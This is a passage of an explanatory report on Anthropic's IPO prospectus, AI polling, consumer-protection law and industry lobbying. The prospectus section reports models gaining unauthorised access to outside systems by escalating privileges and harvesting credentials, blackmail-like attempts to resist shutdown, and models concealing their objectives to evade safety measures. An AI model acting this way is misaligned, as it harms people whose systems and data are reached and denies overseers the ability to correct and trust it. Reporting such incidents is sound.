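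Amodei published his September essay between that draft and the public filing. Writing it to sell shares would have risked delaying the sale. This counts slightly against the theory that he wrote it as a pitch to investors, though lawyers could defend the essay as an argument about policy.

### Why a risk factor is weak evidence

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the main risks of the investment. Companies can be sued for leaving out a risk, but almost never for including one that doesn't happen. In 1975, the Supreme Court decided a case in which Manor Drug Stores complained that Blue Chip Stamps had made its prospectus too gloomy so that Manor wouldn't buy shares. The court ruled that only people who had bought or sold shares could sue for this kind of fraud, so anyone scared away by an exaggerated warning has no claim.

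A warning in a prospectus can be weaker evidence than one in an essay, even though a prospectus carries more legal liability, because lawyers may include the warning whether or not the risk is serious. Suppose they would include it 98% of the time if the risk were serious and 85% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the risk 20% likely to be serious should raise that estimate to only about 22% after reading the warning.

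This applies mainly to sentences about what "could" happen. Statements about past events are different, because a company that invents an event is making a false statement, and it has no reason to invent one that embarrasses it. Companies also get into trouble for describing a past event as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had, and in 2023 an appeals court let shareholders sue over it. Careful lawyers therefore check whether anything described with "may" has already happened. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" are the most informative, because they disclose that this has already happened.

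Liability also doesn't cover human extinction, because it relies on investors who lose money going to court, and none would be left to do so.

### What Anthropic's prospectus contains

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a prospectus.

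The sentence about existential risk is more cautious than the headlines. Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic reports only that people are worried, which would be true even if AI were harmless. The sentence gives no probability, although Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

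In the next part of the warning, Anthropic tells investors in its own voice that there is a risk of AI systems taking "harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because of misalignment, badly specified goals or self-preserving behaviour. It also describes how this could start inside the company. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine that work, plant weaknesses in the training of its successors, or operate "outside of our intended controls".

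The disclosures about past behaviour are stronger evidence. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests, one more than the company had disclosed in July. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also acknowledges that AI models, its own among them, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist shutdown. It acknowledges too that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

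Anthropic adds that it found no evidence that the four models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight. But elsewhere in the filing, it tells investors that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The lack of evidence is therefore less reassuring as models get better at hiding their aims.

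Anthropic also warns that a catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. This matters more to the public than to shareholders, who can lose only what their shares are worth. If an accident caused $500 billion in damage and the company and its insurers could pay $200 billion, the victims would bear the other $300 billion.

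The warning about politics is less hypothetical. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic as saying its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk by then. According to Nolan, a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

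Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. If a swarm of Claude agents shut down a hospital, for example, the hospital's lawyers could cite Amodei's essays to show that the company had foreseen such an attack. His warnings could therefore cost Anthropic money, but only if something went wrong.

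### What a $40 trillion market implies about jobs

Anthropic also has to tell investors how it will make money. It says it believes the work of knowledge workers "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025". Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks its technology could perform virtually all of that work. In the passage he quotes, Anthropic makes a milder claim, describing its "near-term opportunity" as making these workers more productive and so expanding the $40 trillion. It leaves open what happens after that. Still, Anthropic measures its market by what workers produce, which encourages investors to think about salaries. A company that only wanted to sell tools could have used what businesses spend on software instead.

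The figure does not by itself imply mass replacement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which is $67 billion a year, or less than 0.2% of $40 trillion. If Anthropic wanted $400 billion a year, and its customers paid it half of what they gained from Claude, they would have to gain $800 billion, or 2% of the $40 trillion. They could do this by getting 2% more out of their existing staff and selling the extra output, or by replacing about 2% of their staff. For Anthropic to earn $4 trillion a year on the same terms, its customers would have to become 20% more productive or replace about one knowledge worker in five. The number of jobs the business plan threatens depends on how much of the market Anthropic expects to win and on whether its customers can sell more.

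Scherer thinks the market is less than half as big as Anthropic claims. He starts with US wages of about $12 trillion a year and generously assigns two-thirds of them to knowledge workers. He then divides by the US share of the world's knowledge-intensive industry, roughly 43%, to get $18.6 trillion worldwide. But wages leave out the profit employers make from the work, so his figure and Anthropic's measure different things.

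Investors have reason to discount such figures anyway. Anthropic introduces its estimate with "we believe", which gives it the legal protection of an opinion. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) compares the estimate with similar claims by earlier companies. Uber's revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, less than 1% of the $6 trillion it had claimed as its market.

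### The prospectus beside the essays

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its institutions are mature enough to use that power. The prospectus describes many of the same concerns as business risks.

| Subject | Amodei's essays | Prospectus | Wording in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
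| Attacks by AI agents | A swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Systems could take harmful actions "at scale" | Weaker, with no date |
| AI that improves AI | Progress could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Much the same |
| Measuring alignment | An extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment may decline | Stronger |
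| Slowing down | Companies should do it together | Anthropic will not do it alone, according to Mowshowitz | Much the same |
| Jobs | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | AI can make knowledge workers more productive, though displacement is a risk to the business | Weaker |

The quotation about evaluating and safeguarding new models comes from *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

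Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and understates how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

He is right about the sentence on existential risk. Fear of investors' lawsuits cannot explain why it is so mild, because a stronger warning would have protected the company at least as well. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarming buyers or giving future plaintiffs an admission to quote. Either motive would mean that its lawyers and bankers pushed it towards reassurance, the opposite of what people expect from a list of risks. His criticism is less fair to the passages on concealment and unauthorised access, which contain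 specific admissions about Anthropic's own models.

Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had given the same process as a reason to slow down. The two positions are compatible if every company slows down together. If they don't, Anthropic must, by its own account to investors, pursue a process that its chief executive considers dangerous.

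Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing shows who can pause a model's release, and suggests that investors ask whether this authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. As a listed company, Anthropic has to update its risk factors regularly, so outsiders will be able to look for signs by comparing each version with the last. Removing a warning would be more informative than keeping it, because keeping it is the safe choice.

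Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, makes the separate complaint that the prospectus presents harms such as job displacement and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He finds one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of deskilling, in which workers lose abilities they no longer practise. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else.

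A prospectus exists to inform investors, so Anthropic has not hidden anything by leaving these harms out. Some of Chakravorti's examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, also have little to do with the company. But his proposal fits Anthropic's legal form. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He argues that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts more than their results. The public can do little about this, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against the public benefit.

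### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now includes xAI and went public in June 2026. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Ortutay, while Anthropic's took up 93 of 335, even though SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites. One of SpaceX's warnings about AI is that features of its Grok chatbot, such as an "Unhinged" voice mode, could cause legal trouble.

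Anthropic wrote much more than SpaceX under the same law, so the law cannot explain the difference. Anthropic may know of more dangers, or its lawyers may have worried that any omission would look deliberate after its leaders' public warnings. But Musk has warned about AI for longer than Amodei has run a company, so SpaceX's lawyers should have had the same worry. The comparison suggests that Anthropic's culture affected its filing, but page counts don't measure how accurately either company described its risks.

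OpenAI has filed a draft prospectus confidentially, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with Altman's posts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the offering next year. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* presents Anthropic's wording as a precedent. If OpenAI's lawyers copy that wording, investors will learn almost nothing new from it about the danger. OpenAI's account of attacks by its own agents should be more useful, because the company cannot copy that from anyone.

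### Deceptive claims and the Federal Trade Commission

Securities law protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission Act protects customers by banning unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, whether or not the company meant it to. Companies must also have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

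A developer that told customers its agents could not leave a test environment would be making a similar factual claim. Amodei's warning about the internet is much harder to challenge, because it is a forecast in a policy essay, and the US constitution protects political argument more strongly than advertising. Consumer law, like securities law, is therefore tougher on false reassurance than on false alarm. But it also covers exaggerated claims about what a product can do, so if a company falsely said a model was too good at hacking to release, and customers bought its other models because of that, the warning might be deceptive.

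A practice can also be unfair without any false statement if it does substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can therefore investigate an accident even if the company described it truthfully.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, notes that technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before. The investigation began before the accord, in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency also planned to request information from METR. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the early reports did not identify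 any specific conduct under investigation.

By mid-October, the FTC had demanded documents about recent safety incidents, as Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also covered the demands. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. So far the FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

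The subpoenas could produce better evidence than any essay or prospectus because they cover internal documents that employees didn't write for outsiders. If those documents showed that staff considered a model unsafe while the company told customers otherwise, they would support the charge that developers understate the danger. But the investigation may also make companies less open. A developer that discovers another attack by its own models may wonder whether keeping quiet is safer, unless the penalty for concealment is clearly worse than the consequences of disclosure.

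## Effects on public opinion

Most people will never read Anthropic's prospectus or Amodei's essays, but by late 2026 most Americans shared some of the worries in them. They expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, feared it might threaten human survival, and did not trust the people who run AI companies. It is much less clear that the companies' statements caused these views.

### What Americans think about jobs, control and AI companies

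In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expect more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expect fewer jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. People worry less about their own jobs. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% worried last winter that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. That is about 41% of those who were working, because 30% of the sample did not have a job.

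*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which danger concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

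Trust in the companies is low. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% trusted them a lot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier Pew survey in which 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That figure was the same in August 2024, even though the share of people who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44% over the following 18 months. Confidence did become more partisan, with 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans now lacking it.

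None of these questions is about whether executives tell the truth. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll that came closer. Only 26% of respondents thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, and about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity.

If 74% distrust the leaders and 26% call their warnings a stunt, at least 48% distrust the leaders without calling the warnings a stunt. That position is reasonable, since people can believe a car maker that admits its brakes are faulty without trusting it to fix them. But some of the people in this group may be unsure about the warnings rather than believe them.

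| Survey | What it asked | When (2026) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Whether AI will lead to more or fewer US jobs over 20 years | 22–28 June | 3,488 |
| Gallup | Whether AI will increase or reduce US jobs over 10 years | 4–11 May | 3,270 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | How worried people are about losing their job or hours to AI | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | September | 1,202 |
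| Quinnipiac University Poll | How much trust people have in the leaders of AI companies | September | 1,202 |
| Labow | How important human control of AI should be to the government | 24–28 September | 2,140 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | How much confidence people have in US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly" | 17–23 February | 5,119 |
| Landymore | How likely AI is to destroy humanity, and whether leaders' warnings are marketing | September | Over 2,000 |

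### How wording changes the answers

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

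All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the size of the gap depends on which answers people can choose. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In May, 52% chose that answer, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac asks about people's day-to-day lives and doesn't offer the middle answer. In September, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. Because the two polls asked different questions, the 14-point difference between 39% and 53% doesn't show that opinion soured over the summer.

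Support for stopping AI varies in the same way. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

Quinnipiac's question about survival also captures slight worry. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction could truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" cause it. The 73% therefore shows that the worry is widespread, but not how likely people think extinction is.

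### Why a poll after a warning does not show the warning's effect

Quinnipiac introduced its September results with the words "Following recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) similarly said the Politico poll came "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Both get the order of events right, but readers may infer that the warnings caused the fear.

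Other events in those weeks may also have affected public opinion. The public was still learning about attacks by OpenAI's agents, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump was arguing against a slowdown and that data centres had become an issue in major election campaigns. Amodei's essay was partly about the attack on Hugging Face, so a poll cannot separate the effect of his warning from that of the attack.

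A better test compares answers to the same question before and after a warning. By this test, the September warnings had little visible effect. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of people said in March that AI would do more harm than good, and 53% said so in September. Two polls of this size can differ by about 4 points by chance alone. The larger change came before March, when the figure was already 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Pew found in February that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and the Associated Press and NORC found 64% in late September, though the wording of their questions differed slightly.

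The share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% to 46% in the month to the start of October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45%, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

The warnings may still have had an effect that something else cancelled out. They may also have made people more afraid of a takeover without changing whether they think AI is useful in daily life.

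People's own use of AI could have hidden an effect of frightening news on their opinions. In the Annenberg survey last summer, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. If using AI makes people like it more, growing use could offset the effect of such news. But the gap could also exist because people who already dislike AI avoid it, without use changing anyone's mind.

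The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both winter and summer. The share of the full sample expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. A data centre proposed nearby seems a likelier cause of that rise than an executive's essay about extinction, although the survey did not ask for reasons.

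Pew's longer record has the same problem. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. In between, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

Although the total stayed steady from 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Anyone who thinks the industry's warnings shaped opinion has to explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. Young people may have reacted to a worse entry-level job market or to using AI more.

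### Experiments on when AI will arrive

An experiment can show cause and effect because researchers decide at random who reads which message. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including the news they have seen and how much they use AI.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment on 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and published it in *The Journal of Politics*. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the design. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups read a different arrival date for this AI (2026, 2030 or 2060), while a fourth group received no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work and which policies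 they supported.

Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. This is surprising, because a threat 36 years away should frighten people less than one two years away. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. If so, a forecast like Amodei's could be less persuasive because its deadline of one to five years sounds too soon.

However, they did not test how credible people found each forecast, so this is a guess. The result could also be luck, because comparing three groups with a fourth carries a more than 10% chance that at least one difference will look significant even if the dates have no effect. The 2026 and 2030 groups may also have become slightly more worried without the experiment detecting it. If the groups were of equal size, each had 610 people, and a comparison of two groups that small can easily miss a 5-point difference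 in the share who are worried.

When Menon and Zhang combined the three dates, they found a modest rise in concern about unemployment. The university's summary also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the result for 2060. The safest conclusion is that reading any forecast had a small effect and the date made little difference. Support for retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income hardly changed.

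### Experiments on optimistic and pessimistic messages

A larger experiment found clearer effects on what people want from politicians. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read one of three fictitious political statements about automation and AI, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The third combined the two and called the future uncertain.

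| Statement | Change in the share wanting politicians to intervene | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | About 61% |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | About 68% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | About 71% |

The pessimistic statement shifted people's views more than twice as much as the optimistic one. It also made them 12 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their views. Each statement most affected people who had disagreed with it beforehand, which brought the two sides' views slightly closer together.

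The messages did less to make people act. The researchers invited participants to support a petition on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign one. Overall, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why political parties had not made AI a major issue, although their data predate the campaigns of 2026.

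A developer's forecast might not have the same effect as these statements. Each statement combined a prediction with a promise, so the pessimistic version may have raised demand for intervention partly by suggesting that politicians could do something useful. Amodei's essays also combine forecasts with proposals, but a headline about losing half of entry-level jobs usually doesn't mention the proposals.

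People can also change their policy views without hearing any forecast. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and co-authors showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video affected workers' support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not their support for traditional redistribution.

Some critics of the industry say that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms such as bias. Participants were already more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

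*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not test for it in institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time to debate bills and a charity has limited money to spend.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

None of these three experiments varied the speaker while keeping the message the same. Menon and Zhang cited experts, Battiston and colleagues invented a political statement, and Hoes and Gilardi used headlines. Their results show that messages about AI can change opinion, but not whether a message is more or less persuasive when it comes from someone who sells AI.

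Researchers could test whether people find a forecast more likely when an AI executive makes it. They could show everyone the same sentence, such as Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, and attribute it at random to the head of an AI company, a university scientist, a government official or nobody. Suppose 30% of people found the forecast likely when it had no author, 38% when it came from a scientist and 31% when it came from an executive. The executive's name would then add almost nothing, and the public would have become about as worried if the companies had kept quiet and others had said the same things.

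Attributing a warning to an AI executive could make it more or less persuasive. Most Americans distrust AI executives, which should weaken what they say. But executives know their own models and are expected to praise them, which should make their warnings more striking. If an executive's name makes a warning much more persuasive, exaggeration by executives does more damage. If people discount what executives say, a developer that discovers a real danger may need an outside evaluator to announce it.

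The survey experiments also measure the effect of one more message rather than of years of headlines. Participants answered soon after reading, and the effect may have faded within days. But even people who read nothing in an experiment had probably heard warnings about AI before it began, so the experiments could miss much of the effect of those earlier warnings.

### How the industry responds to hostility

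Some executives believe their own industry's statements have turned people against it. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The authorities found a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, then said that "some of the conversation out there" about AI "is not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*).

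Lehane objected both to "doomers" and to people who promise a life of painting watercolours on the beach. He thought AI companies needed to do a "much better job" of explaining why the technology would be good for families and society. Angelo cites an NBC News poll in which 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively, and partly blames the hostility on forecasts by Amodei and Suleyman that AI would take over white-collar work.

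The attack is poor evidence that executives' warnings cause violence. The manifesto suggests what its author feared, but not where the fear came from. Angelo describes a separate case, unrelated to extinction, in which someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres.

Lehane also stood to gain from calmer language, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and Amodei runs a competitor. A warning can be true even if it has bad consequences. A company that knew of a serious danger and kept quiet to avoid angering people would deserve the accusation that developers play down dangers.

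In August, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on the benefits of AI, and said it was surprising that statements by many people developing AI were "so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, thinks such executives mistake objections to AI itself for a messaging problem. A few days earlier, Navigator Research had reported in *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) that people disliked AI companies and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. An essay by the head of one of those companies is unlikely to change those views.

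The surveys mostly support Wilkins. Annenberg found that 57% of Americans expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to do harm there. On privacy, 6% expected help and 69% expected harm. People who had simply picked up executives' pessimism would be less likely to distinguish between uses. Better messaging might still help a little, but Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement reduced the demand for intervention by less than 3 points, and it was not attributed to an AI company.

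## Influence on the regulation of advanced AI

AI developers may have influenced regulation even if their statements had little effect on public opinion, because they can talk directly to the few people who write the rules. Critics often call this regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues set two conditions for capture in their 2024 conference paper, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*: a policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must be the reason it does.

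Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, and it amounts to capture only if it succeeds and the resulting policy is bad for the public. A bad law that legislators wrote without industry's help is not capture. Expert advice can benefit the public or contribute to capture. Suppose a developer correctly tells a regulator that a compulsory safety test fails to detect dangerous models. The public gains if the regulator brings in a better test, even if the new test also saves the developer money. But if the regulator just drops the old test, the developer has used accurate information to get a weaker rule.

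In public debate, "capture" usually means that large companies ask for strict rules to keep out small competitors, an idea that goes back to a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler. Wei and colleagues define it to also include companies that get rules weakened, and they add that some accusations of capture are self-interested. An investor in AI startups, for example, benefits if legislators dismiss every safety rule as a plot by big companies.

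### What policy experts said about industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

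| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider, for instance by warning of an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models while publicising their best uses |
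| Status | 7 | Presenting people who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage, which then influences policymakers |

These figures measure how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how well it works. Developers' public warnings and reassurances mostly belong under agenda-setting. So do their voluntary safety policies, because a legislator looking for a template for a law may copy what companies already do.

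Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted it was happening. One reasoned that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, which is no longer true. The other thought regulation could hardly keep out competitors when a training run already costs a billion dollars, and that argument is still a good one.

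Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private. If so, the companies' public statements are a poor guide to what they ask legislators for.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined agenda-setting in six Senate hearings on AI oversight, which produced about 15 hours of testimony. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but the paper's figures support a weaker claim. It lists ten industry representatives and gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Its appendix names more than 16 people, so 21 is more plausible, which would make industry's share a little under half.

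The ten seem to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio. The appendix classes both academics partly as industry, although they have criticised how companies develop AI. Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke for AI developers. Other witnesses came from Nvidia, IBM, universities, news organisations and small companies that make or detect synthetic media.

Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared, one of which was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman said that future tools might help cure cancer, but that current ones could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Such optimism also came from outside industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the open letter asking for a pause,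 put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

The second idea was that nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies protect American values by building AI, so heavy regulation would be un-American or would help China.

Together, these ideas favoured light rules. IBM's witness asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and Altman wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects. The same ideas made a pause, or limits on what companies may build, seem unrealistic.

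Leach shows that witnesses and senators said similar things, but not that the senators learned them from the witnesses. The paper pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and the Nvidia scientist did not testify until the third, in September. Also, not every senator favoured light rules. That September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models, though Congress did not adopt their plan.

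### Lobbying and election spending

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work on AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This total covers every client with an interest in AI, not just developers. The watchdog group Issue One compiled figures on the largest companies' federal lobbying spending between April and June 2026.

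| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The totals for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft also include lobbying on subjects such as privacy and competition law. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. On US disclosure forms, companies list the subjects and bills they lobbied on but need not state which side they took, so the forms can't be used to total the spending for and against regulation.

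Election spending is easier to classify. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

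A rival network, Public First, favours tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier models. Bores lost in June. A defeat like that may deter other legislators from proposing similar bills, an influence that would be important but hard to measure. Bores thought the spending had also drawn attention to AI as an issue.

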